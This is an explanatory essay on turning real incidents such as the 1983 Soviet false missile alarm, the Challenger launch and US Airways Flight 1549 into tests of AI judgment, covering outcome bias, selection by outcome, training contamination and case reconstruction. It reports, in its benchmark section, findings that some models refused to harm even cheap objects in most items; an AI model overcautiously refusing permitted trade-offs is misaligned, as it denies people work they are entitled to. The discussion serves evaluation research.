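# Testing AI Judgment on Reconstructed Real Incidents

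## What it means to test an AI on a real past decision

Records of accidents, medical errors and political crises describe decisions people made under uncertainty and what happened next. Evaluators of AI systems can turn these records into tests by giving a model the facts that were available at the time, asking it to decide, and scoring its decision. The real event is the *incident*, and the test item built from it is a *case*. Evaluators use these tests to learn about a model's judgment before anyone relies on it in a clinic or a control room.

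### The parts of a case

A false missile alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983 is a convenient example because the incident was short and depended on one man's decision. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow where officers checked satellite warnings of American missile launches. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren and a red screen reading "launch", then four more launches, after which the computers changed their alert to "missile strike". They rated the alert's reliability "highest". His instructions were to go by the computer readouts. Radar operators, whom the protocol treated as a support service, said they had registered no missiles. Petrov rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew the alarm was false.

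The *decision point* is the moment at which the evaluator asks the model to choose. In Petrov's case, the natural decision point is after the fifth launch and before the phone call. The evaluator could also ask at the first siren, when Petrov had one missile on the screen and no pattern to reason from, but that would be a different and probably harder case.

The *information set* is everything Petrov knew or could have found out by the decision point, and nothing later. It includes the five launches, the "highest" rating, and his reasons for doubt. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not a handful (Korducki, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, 2025). The satellites had joined the warning system only that year (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The alert had also cleared 28 or 29 levels of checks, which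 he found suspiciously clean. But Cold War tensions made a real attack more plausible, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

The information set leaves out the cause of the alarm because Petrov had no way of knowing it in the bunker. Forden and colleagues' best guess is that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

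The *options* are hard to pin down. Petrov could confirm the attack, report a malfunction, or say that he did not know yet, but accounts differ on what he did. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that he decided not to notify his superiors at all. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and add that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have been calling him for information. The BBC and Korducki both say he reported a malfunction by phone. An evaluator has to settle this because keeping silent and reporting a malfunction carry different risks. Petrov's action is the *choice*. The *outcome* is that no missiles arrived and, a few days later, he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

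### Putting the case to a model

To run the case, the evaluator writes out the information set and gives it to a *language model*, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. The model might pick a letter from a list of options or write several paragraphs that end with a decision.

A *grader* then scores the answer. Multiple-choice answers need only a key, which someone has to write and defend. For free text, evaluators use either people, preferably experts in the field, or a second language model that receives the case, the answer and scoring instructions. Experts are slow and expensive. A model can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it may miss the same things as the model it is scoring.

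A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the *training cutoff*. The data may also include the test questions, the answers, or other material that gives the answers away, which researchers call *contamination*. Newspapers, broadcasters and encyclopedias have told Petrov's story many times, so a current model's training data almost certainly includes how it ended.

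### A good decision and a good result

Petrov's call turned out to be right, but a grader has to be able to judge whether it was a good decision without looking at the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards on this point: "A decision is therefore a bet", which people should judge by the stakes and the odds.

Both good and poor decisions can have good or bad results. A surgeon who recommends an operation with excellent odds has made a sound recommendation even if the patient dies on the table. *I would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong*, an essay on medical decisions, gives the example of a drunk who drives home safely. His decision was bad whether or not he crashed. An evaluator who graded these decisions by their outcomes would be correct when the patient recovered or the drunk crashed, but would mark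 the surgeon wrong whenever the patient died and the drunk right whenever he got home.

The Petrov case can be written as a bet. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence he had, that the attack was real. Let *M* be the harm of calling a real attack a malfunction, and *F* the harm of confirming a false one. Reporting a malfunction is the better bet if

*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Thirty years later Petrov put the odds at 50-50. With *p* at one half, the right decision depends only on which mistake would have been worse. Forden and colleagues say that Soviet ground radars might give fifteen minutes' warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to thirty, so *M* is something like the loss of fifteen minutes in a nuclear war. *F* depends on what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed warning. According to the BBC, retaliation was almost certain. Pavel Podvig, a specialist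 on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. He said the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, and would have fired only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. If Podvig is right, *F* is far smaller than in the popular story. *M* is smaller too, because leaders who meant to wait for explosions had less use for an early warning.

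People can therefore disagree about the grade, but the twenty-three minutes that passed without a strike have no bearing on it. If five real missiles had been in the air and the readings in the bunker had been the same, *p*, *M* and *F* would also have been the same, and the decision would have been exactly as good.

Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting", according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation leaders. The correct play is the one most likely to win, even if that likelihood is only 51 percent. A player who keeps making 51 percent plays will lose about 49 of every hundred hands without having made a mistake. An incident is like a single hand, so its outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was good.

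Outcomes can still be evidence of how good a decision was. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a crash as a sign of a bad decision, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. They call relying on the outcome a bias only when the judge already has all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. A well-built case should meet that condition, since the evaluator wrote the information set and the grader can read it. The condition fails if the model brings in knowledge that is not on the page.

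### Judgment, knowledge and reading the scene

A model could get the Petrov case wrong because it doesn't know what a nuclear first strike would look like, or because it misreads the radar operators' report. It could also understand both and still choose badly, which is the failure a test of judgment is meant to detect. The National Academies guide similarly distinguishes factual competence, which is having an accurate picture of the situation, from value competence, which is choosing in line with what the decision-maker or the organisation cares about.

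Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, separated these in a very simple setting. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find its way across a text grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers trained probes, which are classifiers that read information out of a model's internal activations, to estimate where the model believed it was. They inferred from its moves which squares it valued, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's estimated beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Yet the probes located it less accurately after the reasoning than before, so the better choices had not come from a more accurate picture of the grid. In three failures that the researchers describe,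 the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

Nobody can compute the best move for the duty officer in the 1983 Soviet missile false alarm. An evaluator can still ask the model separate questions, such as how likely a real attack is and what the officer should do, and see which answer is wrong.

Many tests that use accident material don't require the model to make a decision. *AccidentBench* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2,000 videos, 83 percent of them of vehicle accidents and the rest of ships and aircraft, with some 19,000 questions about time, space and intent. One sample question is how many moving cars came from the opposite direction in the third accident, and another is whether a red vehicle is in front of or behind a person standing near the driver of a blue bus. GPT-5, a 2025 model that has since been overtaken, averaged 37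 percent on the hardest version of the vehicle questions and 18 percent on the longest videos. These scores mostly measure whether a model can follow what is happening in a video, which is necessary for good judgment but not the same as it.

One of the sample questions under intent comes close to a decision. It asks the model to take the place of the driver who broke the traffic rule and list the actions that would avoid the collision. But the model already knows there is a collision to avoid, which the driver did not. A prompt in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a study of driving models that work from video and text, goes further and ties the correct action to the outcome. If the car with the camera was in an accident, the correct action is what it should have done beforehand. If there was no accident, the correct action is to keep going, even if the driver was tailgating.

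Investigating an incident is also different from making a decision during one. In *Before the Action* (2026), the model plays a safety investigator who reads the factual record of an incident and proposes hypotheses about causes and weak points, with evidence for each. This requires careful reasoning from real material, but unlike Petrov, an investigator has the record of the whole event and as much time as the inquiry allows.

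### Real incidents and invented ones

Evaluators could avoid most of this trouble by inventing their scenarios, and many do. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), in *MANAGERBENCH*, had three language models write workplace dilemmas in which one option meets a business target but harms people, and the other is safe but misses the target. They crossed eleven domains with eight kinds of harm and four incentives, then varied the share of people harmed (5 or 15 percent) and the size of the benefit (10 or 50 percent). Of the 2,440 items in the final set, 1,012 form a control set in which the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects, to detect models that refuse everything.

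The control set earned its place. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96 percent of items, which sounds excellent until one sees that it accepted damage to the furniture in only 13 percent. GPT-4o had the opposite profile, at 44 and 97 percent. When the researchers asked the models directly how harmful the options were, their ratings agreed with those of human judges, so Simhi and colleagues put the failures down to priorities and not to a failure to see harm. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but the design still shows what invention buys: volume, control over one variable at a time, and no real ending for a model to remember. (Published items can still leak into later training data, along with their answers.)

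Invented dilemmas are tidier than real decisions. Annotators gave the dilemmas with human harm a respectable average of 4 out of 5 for realism, but a real manager seldom gets a figure for how many workers will be hurt, or has exactly two options. Petrov had instruments that disagreed, a protocol that pointed one way and training that pointed the other, and a colleague shouting at him to stay calm and do his job. No author had arranged the evidence to have an answer. The stakes were also real, so nobody can dismiss the dilemma as contrived. And a serious incident often leads to an expert inquiry, whose investigators may spend months establishing who knew what and when, work that no evaluator could afford to commission. But investigators have interests of their own. Petrov believed that the people who investigated him wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service.

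Each past event also happened only once. *CrashGym* (2026) tests AI agents in simulated market crashes because historical data lacks the results of actions that nobody took. A simulator can supply those results, but its markets are synthetic. For the 1983 incident, there is only Podvig's informed opinion about what a confirmed alarm would have led to.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios that two international relations experts drew from research on nuclear crises and proliferation, then generalised until they no longer described any particular historical case. The researchers could then swap one country for another within a scenario. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, a pattern that no single historical crisis could have exposed. The researchers did not define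 correct answers, and they put every prompt to each model five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so a single answer to the Petrov case, right or wrong, would be fairly weak evidence about a model's judgment.

Real incidents also bring four problems of their own. People mostly write up events that ended in disaster or came close, so a collection of incidents is a skewed sample of decisions. The writers know how the event ended, and their accounts reveal it, as the title *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* does. A grader who knows that no missiles came is likely to rate Petrov's decision more highly than the evidence he had warrants, which is *outcome bias*. And the model may recognise the night of 26 September 1983 and answer from *outcome memory*, which is what it learned in training about how the event ended.

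## Which incidents are recorded, and why disasters alone mislead

An evaluator who wants more cases like Petrov's has to start from written records. Most of the material comes from six kinds of record.

| Record | Who writes it | Purpose | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident board report | Investigators at a public agency, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) or Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | To find the cause and prevent a repeat | A crash, or a chemical release that kills, seriously injures or does heavy damage |
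| Confidential near-miss report | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, writing to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs | To warn others of a hazard | The reporter's own decision to write |
| Hospital incident review | Hospital staff, sometimes with outside experts | To find contributing causes and recommend changes | A report of harm or, less often, of a narrow escape |
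| Malpractice claim file | Lawyers, insurers and the experts they hire | To settle who pays | An injured patient or a relative decides to claim |
| Engineering post-mortem | The team that ran the system | To repair it and prevent a repeat | An outage or data loss above a threshold the company sets |
| Crisis archive | Officials at the time, historians later | To run a government, then to explain what it did | A confrontation that reaches senior officials, then declassification |

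For a test, the most important difference between disasters and near misses is how much detail their records contain. After a crash caused by ice, investigators may spend a year on a report that times the crew's exchanges to the second. A crew that met the same ice and landed safely might leave one line in a maintenance log. A record's purpose also limits what it contains. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, aimed mainly to prevent a recurrence and did not interpret its mandate as requiring a detailed evaluation of the whole shuttle. Its report therefore covers the failed joint in much more detail than other risks that NASA accepted without coming to harm.

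Confidential reporting covers more incidents because nobody has to get hurt first. A pilot who reports an unintended violation to ASRS within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, which gives pilots a good reason to report mistakes that ended well. But pilots can only report mistakes they noticed, and NASA removes names and other identifying details, so an evaluator has little chance of verifying a report.

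Hospitals have some discretion over what they investigate, and the harm done probably influences the choice. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three short incidents based on real ones and varied only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants' average rating of the importance of investigating was 4.09 when the patient suffered little or no harm, 4.48 after severe harm and 4.73 after a death. The participants were recruited on social media and thought every version worth investigating, so their survey answers don't show how many reviews never happen. Still, a hospital with staff for only a few investigations a month will presumably choose the deaths, and the same mistake will then be recorded only when it kills someone.

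### Selection by outcome

*Selection by outcome* means choosing decisions for a collection by how they turned out. A case in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) shows the effect. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction but discussed with her trying a constipation medicine first, to spare her the radiation and contrast dye of a CT scan. The medicine didn't work, and the next day a scan found an obstruction that needed surgery. An expert panel thought that whether this was an error depended on how likely the obstruction had looked on the first day. If she had only been constipated, most people would have called the same choice good practice, and a panel on diagnostic error would have had no reason to discuss her case.

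Suppose that 1,000 site managers see the same warning sign, such as an odd pressure reading, and that if they all carry on working, 20 will have an accident. An evaluator who works from accident reports finds only those 20. In each case the manager carried on and people got hurt, so the evaluator marks "stop" as the correct answer. A model that always answers "stop" scores 20 out of 20 without using any judgment.

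Whether stopping was right depends on what it costs. Let *C* be the cost of stopping, *L* the loss from an accident and *p* the probability of an accident if work continues. Assume for now that stopping removes the danger. A manager who stops pays *C* for certain. One who carries on pays *L* with probability *p*, which averages *p* × *L*. Stopping is therefore the better bet when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

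Here *p* is 20 in 1,000, or 0.02, so stopping is the better choice only if an accident is more than 50 times as bad as a stop. Over the 1,000 cases, the total loss is 1,000*C* from stopping every time and 20*L* from carrying on every time, and the two are equal when *L* is 50*C*.

A model that reads the rest of the evidence would stop before 18 of the 20 accidents and would stop needlessly in 98 of the other 980 cases.

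| Policy | Score on the 20 accidents | Total cost if *L* = 30*C* | Total cost if *L* = 200*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 20 of 20 | 1,000*C* | 1,000*C* |
| Always carry on | 0 of 20 | 600*C* | 4,000*C* |
| Read the evidence | 18 of 20 | 176*C* | 516*C* |

The model that reads the evidence has by far the lowest total loss under either weighting of accidents against stops, but it scores below the printed card on the accident-only test. When an accident is weighted 30 times as heavily as a stop, the policy with the highest total loss of the three gets full marks on that test.

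The Petrov inequality is the same rule, except that it counts the harm of acting only when the alarm is false, whereas *C* here is counted either way. If only the needless stops count, the break-even ratio is 980 to 20, or 49. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the Petrov form. In one of its examples, a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 500, so a model should act once *p* × 500 exceeds (1 − *p*) × 100, which happens when *p* is above one sixth. Some of its prompts leave out one or both costs, and the model has to state what is missing before it decides.

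An evaluator who has only the accident reports is missing a different number, *p*. Twenty accidents would produce the same reports whether they came from 1,000 decisions or 40. Better reports would not help, because *p* also depends on how many people carried on and had nothing to report.

The harm done by needless stops is hard to see for a similar reason. In medicine, a needless stop is often an unnecessary test or treatment. Zwaan and Singh discuss overdiagnosis, in which a doctor correctly finds a disease that would never have troubled the patient. They cite research suggesting that one in three breast cancers found by screening is overdiagnosed. But researchers get such estimates by comparing large groups, and often nobody can tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed, so there may be no individual case to use in a test.

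### The O-rings on *Challenger*

The decision to launch *Challenger* is the standard example of what happens when people look only at bad outcomes. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference with NASA that the rings might not seal in the cold. Accounts put the forecast for the next morning just below freezing, between 26 and 31°F. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, a year before, and hot gas had got past the primary ring in two joints. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

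Seven earlier flights had heat damage to the rings in these joints. On a plot of damage against temperature, the seven points form a rough U from 53°F to 75°F, with the worst flight at the cold end and the next worst at the warm end. Cherry's teaching handout, *Challenger*, reprints this plot and the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. According to the paper, the plot was important in the discussion, and people concluded from it that the flight history held no evidence of a temperature effect.

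The plot leaves out the flights with no damage, which the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes. Damage occurred on three of the 20 flights with rings at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. With the undamaged flights all at the warm end, the damaged flight at 75°F looks like an exception. Cherry also considers what would have happened if that flight had damaged one ring instead of two. With so few points, that change would have removed the U, and people might have read even the seven-point plot correctly.

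Dalal and colleagues then estimated the probability that mattered for the launch, that of a catastrophic joint failure and not just damage. Using 23 of the 24 earlier flights, they put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced the probability to about 2 percent but not eliminated it, so the stopping rule has to be adjusted to multiply the loss by the reduction in probability, here about 0.11. Delay was the better choice if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, which it obviously was.

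That estimate does reach 22 degrees below any temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, drew a similar plot and argued in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997) that such an analysis before the launch would have revealed considerable risk. FlowingData's *a path for redesign as critique in visualization* (2015) includes the objection that Tufte knew the answer, and that most of the visual effect comes from one extreme point, without which the trend is much weaker. That is a fair complaint about the plot, but the case against launching also rested on a bench test the engineers had from the previous June. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

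It is also unclear who saw which plot. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a defence of the engineers against Tufte, says they had tried to get the launch temperatures for all the flights and did not have them. Tufte complained that the 13 charts the engineers sent to NASA gave temperatures for only two launches. Neither account fits easily with a seven-point plot at the centre of the discussion. The Commission, however, does say that managers compared only the damaged flights by temperature and gave the subject limited attention. An evaluator who gives a model the famous plot may be giving it something nobody had in that form on the night.

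### The same decision at a racetrack

Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin turned the launch into a business-school exercise called Carter Racing, in which a motor-racing team has to decide whether to race on a cold morning. Their later *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) is nearly identical. The team's engine has failed in seven of 24 outings, at temperatures between 53 and 82°F. The engine mechanic suspects the cold. The chief mechanic graphs the seven failures, which are spread across the range, and concludes that temperature is not the problem. It is 40 degrees outside, and BJ James, one of the owners, has an hour to decide. In the second part, James objects that an engine also failed at 75 degrees, the temperature of the awkward shuttle flight.

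Racing looks like the better choice financially. If the team withdraws, it recovers half of its $15,000 entry fee, but the tyre sponsor will want $25,000 back and will leave. A top-five finish should bring in $1 million a year from that sponsor, while another blown engine would lose the team both the sponsor and a $500,000 oil contract. The car has finished in the top five in half of its starts this season and blown an engine in 29 percent, but the 29 percent is an average over warmer days. To discover this, a student has to notice that 17 races are missing from the graph and ask what the temperature was at each.

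The disguise changes how likely failure must be to justify holding back. With seven lives at stake on *Challenger*, a modest probability of failure was enough to justify a delay. In the race version, the loss is money and the prize is large, so withdrawing makes sense only if failure is quite likely. A cautious person could have made the right decision about *Challenger* without understanding the flight history, but would need to understand the race data to have a good reason for withdrawing.

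People find this difficult even with all the data in hand. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave a modified version of the case to graduate business students in Paris. It included one graph of races with failures and another of races without, drawn to different vertical scales. They changed the case's name so that nobody could look up the solution, and kept only the 290 students who were certain they didn't know it. Of the 108 who had not yet been trained, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 who had already played a video game that teaches people to look for evidence against their own beliefs. Grades, admission-test scores and a short test of reflective thinking did not predict who would race.

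There appears to be no published test of language models on Carter Racing. The closest may be *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which varied the severity of a possible harm, its probability and the cost of inspecting for it, and recorded whether four models inspected before they acted. Expected-value reasoning, a form of the stopping rule, accounted for at least 92 percent of the reasons the models gave for inspecting and at least 99 percent of those for skipping. So models readily weigh probabilities against costs. Carter Racing tests whether they first notice that the probability they were given comes from the wrong set of races.

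In the same study, each model's inspection rate varied by 10 to 16 percentage points across five domains, including healthcare and content moderation, although the researchers had balanced the other factors across them. Disguising an incident by moving the decision from a launch pad to a racetrack could therefore change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Adding the cases where nothing happened

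The obvious fix is to add *matched non-events*, real cases with similar warning signs in which nothing went wrong. In the example of the 1,000 managers, an evaluator might keep the 20 accidents and draw 20 of the other 980 cases at random. The model that always stops is then marked wrong on half the cases, while the model that reads the evidence stops in 18 of the 20 accidents and, on average, two of the 20 non-events.

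Each non-event in the sample stands for 49 in the world, so the two needless stops represent the 98 in the earlier table. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare patients with an equal number of healthy people, because they can't tell from that comparison how common the disease is. An evaluator who doesn't weight the non-events treats the warning sign as if it led to an accident half the time.

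As in the Petrov case, the outcome doesn't determine how an answer is graded, so an accident and a non-event described with the same evidence need the same answer in the key. Matched pairs help test judgment when their evidence differs in a way a careful reader could use, as the temperature did for the O-rings.

Near misses are useful because they show how close the danger came. No shuttle joint had failed catastrophically before *Challenger*, so all the flight evidence about cold came from O-rings that had scorched but held, or had come back clean. But people can take a near miss as reassurance. In April 1985 a primary ring in another type of joint, at the nozzle, never sealed, and the backup ring eroded but held. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's booster manager then placed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for every flight that followed. *The Normalization of Deviance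 in AI Development* (2026), which uses *Challenger* as a case study, describes how NASA came to treat each flight that returned safely as confirmation that the design was safe. A test case built from a near miss therefore needs to include the state of the rings as well as the safe return of the crew.

These near misses are public mainly because the inquiry into the eventual disaster published them. Six months before the launch, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice-president that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Without the accident, that memo would probably have stayed in the company's files. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* chose its disasters because they are documented in ways that intact organisations don't make public. It acknowledges that such cases show how failures develop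 but not how often they happen.

Even with full access, matching is awkward because the evaluator has to decide which signs count as similar, and usually learns which signs mattered from the accident. An evaluator who starts from *Challenger* will look for cold launches, but someone working at NASA in 1985 could have worried about the putty in the joints, the leak-check pressure or something unrelated to the boosters.

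One way around this is to start from the warning sign and follow every case forward. A hospital could take all the patients who came in during one year with abdominal pain and a possible obstruction, and record what each physician knew and chose before anyone looks up how the patients fared. This takes far more work than reading a file of complaints, and it only works if the physicians wrote down their reasoning. Zwaan and Singh add that chart reviews and patients' reports turn up different kinds of error, so they recommend combining sources. Risk analyses can also help, since people sometimes write them before anything goes wrong. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes one that began in 1988, when NASA invited an outside researcher to study parts of the shuttle. The researcher chose the heat-protection tiles because the head of the mission-safety office and some astronauts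 worried about them.

Decisions to stop remain the hardest to use. An evaluator can find out whether an accident followed a decision to carry on, but when a manager stops, usually nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. If Thiokol's managers had backed their engineers and *Challenger* had flown safely on a warmer day, the record would show a delayed launch and a dispute about rubber seals, and nobody could tell whether the delay had saved anyone.

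## Rebuilding what was known when the decision was made

The people who write incident records usually already know how the event ended. Reconstruction means working back from the record to what was known when the decision was made. Teachers at business schools and military colleges have long done something similar. They describe a real decision up to the moment when the person in charge has to choose, then ask students what they would do. One known weakness is that students start looking for clues in how the case is written instead of thinking about the problem. If the case spends a paragraph on a supplier's debts, they can guess that the debts probably matter. Language models are good at picking up such cues, so evaluators have the same difficulty.

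### Dating every fact

A fact about an incident usually has two dates: when it became true, and when the decision-maker could first have known it. Only the date of knowledge counts. For a fact *f*, let *a*(*f*) be the earliest time at which the decision-maker knew it or could have found it out with the people, instruments and time at hand. For a decision point *t*, the information set is

*I*(*t*) = { *f* : *a*(*f*) ≤ *t* }.

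The facts available to Petrov don't include the sunlight on the clouds that probably set off his alarm, even though it was there before the siren sounded. They also exclude anything that would take ten minutes to look up if an officer has only two minutes to decide.

Deciding what people "could have found out" takes some care. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, separates data that were physically available from data that people could take in while busy with other things. In 1995 an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, turned left towards the mountains and crashed. Boeing later listed the cues that would have shown the pilots the turn, including a curved path on the map display, a bank angle of about 16 degrees and moving heading indicators. By the definition above, the turn belongs in the information set, because the pilots could have looked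 at these cues. But a case that states "the aircraft is turning left, away from its route" gives the model a conclusion that the pilots would have had to work out from a full instrument panel while preparing for a change of runway. A fairer case gives the model these readings along with all the others on the panel.

### Working back from the report on Flight 1549

The NTSB's report on US Airways Flight 1549 is good material for trying this. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. It lost almost all thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River, where rescuers reached everyone. The report mentions the river in its first sentence and gives the probable cause in its second paragraph, so an evaluator can't use it unedited. It also has a cockpit timeline accurate to the second.

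The decision point comes first, because every other step depends on *t*. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, said "birds" at 1527:10. Twenty-three seconds later he told the controller that he was turning back towards LaGuardia. At 1528:05 the controller asked if he wanted to try for runway 13 there, and he answered, "we're unable. we may end up in the Hudson". At 1528:46 he asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and about half a minute later he said they couldn't make it. So he settled on the river over roughly two minutes. Dekker warns that investigators tend to identify decision points that the people involved never experienced as choices. The controller's question at 1528:05 makes a good decision point because the controller explicitly offered the captain an option and he had to answer.

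The next step is to date the facts.

| Fact | True from | Crew could know it from | In the set at 1528:05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both engines are losing thrust | The bird strike | 1527:14 | Yes |
| The aircraft is too slow for the best chance of a restart | The bird strike | The checklist, just before 1528:05 | Yes |
| The engines are too damaged to restart | The bird strike | Examination of the engines after the accident | No |
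| The left engine seems to be recovering a little | 1528:25 | 1528:25 | No |
| An immediate turn would just have reached LaGuardia | The bird strike | Simulator trials after the accident | No |
| Ditching gave the best chance of survival | (a judgment) | The NTSB's findings | No |

The engine damage is the easiest of these to get wrong. The birds wrecked both engines within seconds, and according to the NTSB's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, nothing the pilots did could have restarted them. No cockpit instrument showed this, and the crew spent time trying. An evaluator who dates the damage by when it happened, rather than when the crew could have known about it, will include it in the case. The model will then skip the restart and appear to have better judgment than the crew because it has information they lacked.

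CBS News' *NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia* reported that an immediate return succeeded in the simulator, "barely". But it also quoted the investigators' point that an immediate turn leaves out the time a crew needs to recognise a bird strike and decide what to do, so nobody was in a position to turn back that soon.

An information set is also specific to one person. The captain began his distress call with "mayday", but the controller never received that part because another pilot was transmitting on the same frequency. A case about the controller therefore has to leave the word out, though a case about the captain can include it.

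Once the facts have dates, the evaluator can delete whatever comes after *t*. The evaluator also has to delete explanations, which are harder to spot because they often look like descriptions. The investigators of the Cali crash concluded that the crew had been in a hurry. Dekker objects that they based this on remarks scattered over more than half an hour, such as a request to "keep the speed up in the descent", each of which had its own reason at the time. A case that opened with "the crew was in a hurry" would present the investigators' theory as fact. Statements about what would have prevented the accident have to be removed too, because they more or less give away the answer.

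Dekker's method for investigators is a useful guide for case writers. The investigator first lays out the events in the words that people in the job would use, and splits a long sequence into episodes. For each episode, the investigator works out what the equipment was doing, then what people were trying to achieve and where they were looking. Psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness" come in only at the last step, which a case writer can skip.

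Besides deleting material, the evaluator has to restore what the report's authors left out. They knew what mattered and dropped most of the rest. The NTSB's narrative of Flight 1549 takes about five pages, while the cockpit transcript in the appendix takes more than fifty. The evaluator can restore the missing material from transcripts, logs and memos by following a rule, such as including every exchange in the three minutes before *t*, whether or not it turned out to matter. For *Challenger*, the equivalent would be to give the putty and the leak-check pressure as much space as they had in the engineers' papers at the time. Without such a rule, the evaluator will tend to restore the signals that now seem interesting.

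The last step is to check for leaks. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) does this for a different kind of test, in which models work out cause and effect among named variables. It distinguishes a model that recognises a well-known benchmark from one that picks up the answer from descriptions written during preparation. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read everything the tested models saw and rate both risks, and they describe its ratings as informed assessment, not objective measurement. The distinction also matters for accidents because the remedies differ. The evaluator needs a better disguise if readers recognise Flight 1549, but has to rewrite the text if readers who have never heard of the flight can still guess that it landed in the river.

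Rebuilding what was known is easier when someone wrote a suitable document before the outcome. *Augur* (2026) describes a system for rehearsing how people will react to product and policy changes. In its test set, Gold-50, each system sees only the policy or product document as it stood before anyone knew the result. The researchers withhold the list of sources and their note on what decided the outcome. Accidents seldom have such a document, although a cockpit transcript cut off at *t* is close.

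### HypoArena: one agent drafts, another audits

Few evaluators could work through hundreds of reports by hand this way. HypoArena, the benchmark in *Before the Action*, automates much of the work. Its 988 cases come from research papers, company filings, engineering post-mortems and accident reports. The 103 safety cases all come from CSB and NTSB reports released in 2025 or later, a cutoff meant to reduce the chance that a model saw them in training.

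For a safety case, a drafting agent running on GPT-5.4 reads the official report and writes the *context*, the text the tested model will see. The agent may not search the web. The researchers instruct it to keep the timeline with exact times and readings, the equipment, the weather, the procedures and maintenance history, the alarms and their status, earlier near misses and the physical evidence. It must leave out the agency's probable cause, conclusions and recommendations, and any explanation made after the event.

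An auditing agent then compares the draft with the report. It rejects any draft that reveals the probable cause, uses causal language such as "contributed to", reads like a summary of findings, or has too little detail to reason from. The drafting agent gets a list of the problems and tries again until a draft passes or the agents reach the round limit.

In the next stage the drafting agent writes reference hypotheses about what went wrong, each with its evidence. It first identifies the agency's stated cause, then deliberately frames its hypotheses at a different level of detail or from another angle. The auditor makes three checks on the result:

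- **Leakage:** does the context reveal the hidden hypothesis?
- **Faithfulness:** does the original report support the hypothesis?
- **Supportability:** does the evidence give the hypothesis enough grounding?

This division of labour is sensible because a model that has just written a text is poorly placed to notice what the text gives away. But HypoArena's contexts continue past the accident and stop before the investigators' conclusion, so they include wreckage, damage and other observations made after the accident. That suits a test in which the model plays the investigator. A test of the original decision would need a much earlier cutoff, which would remove a good part of the context.

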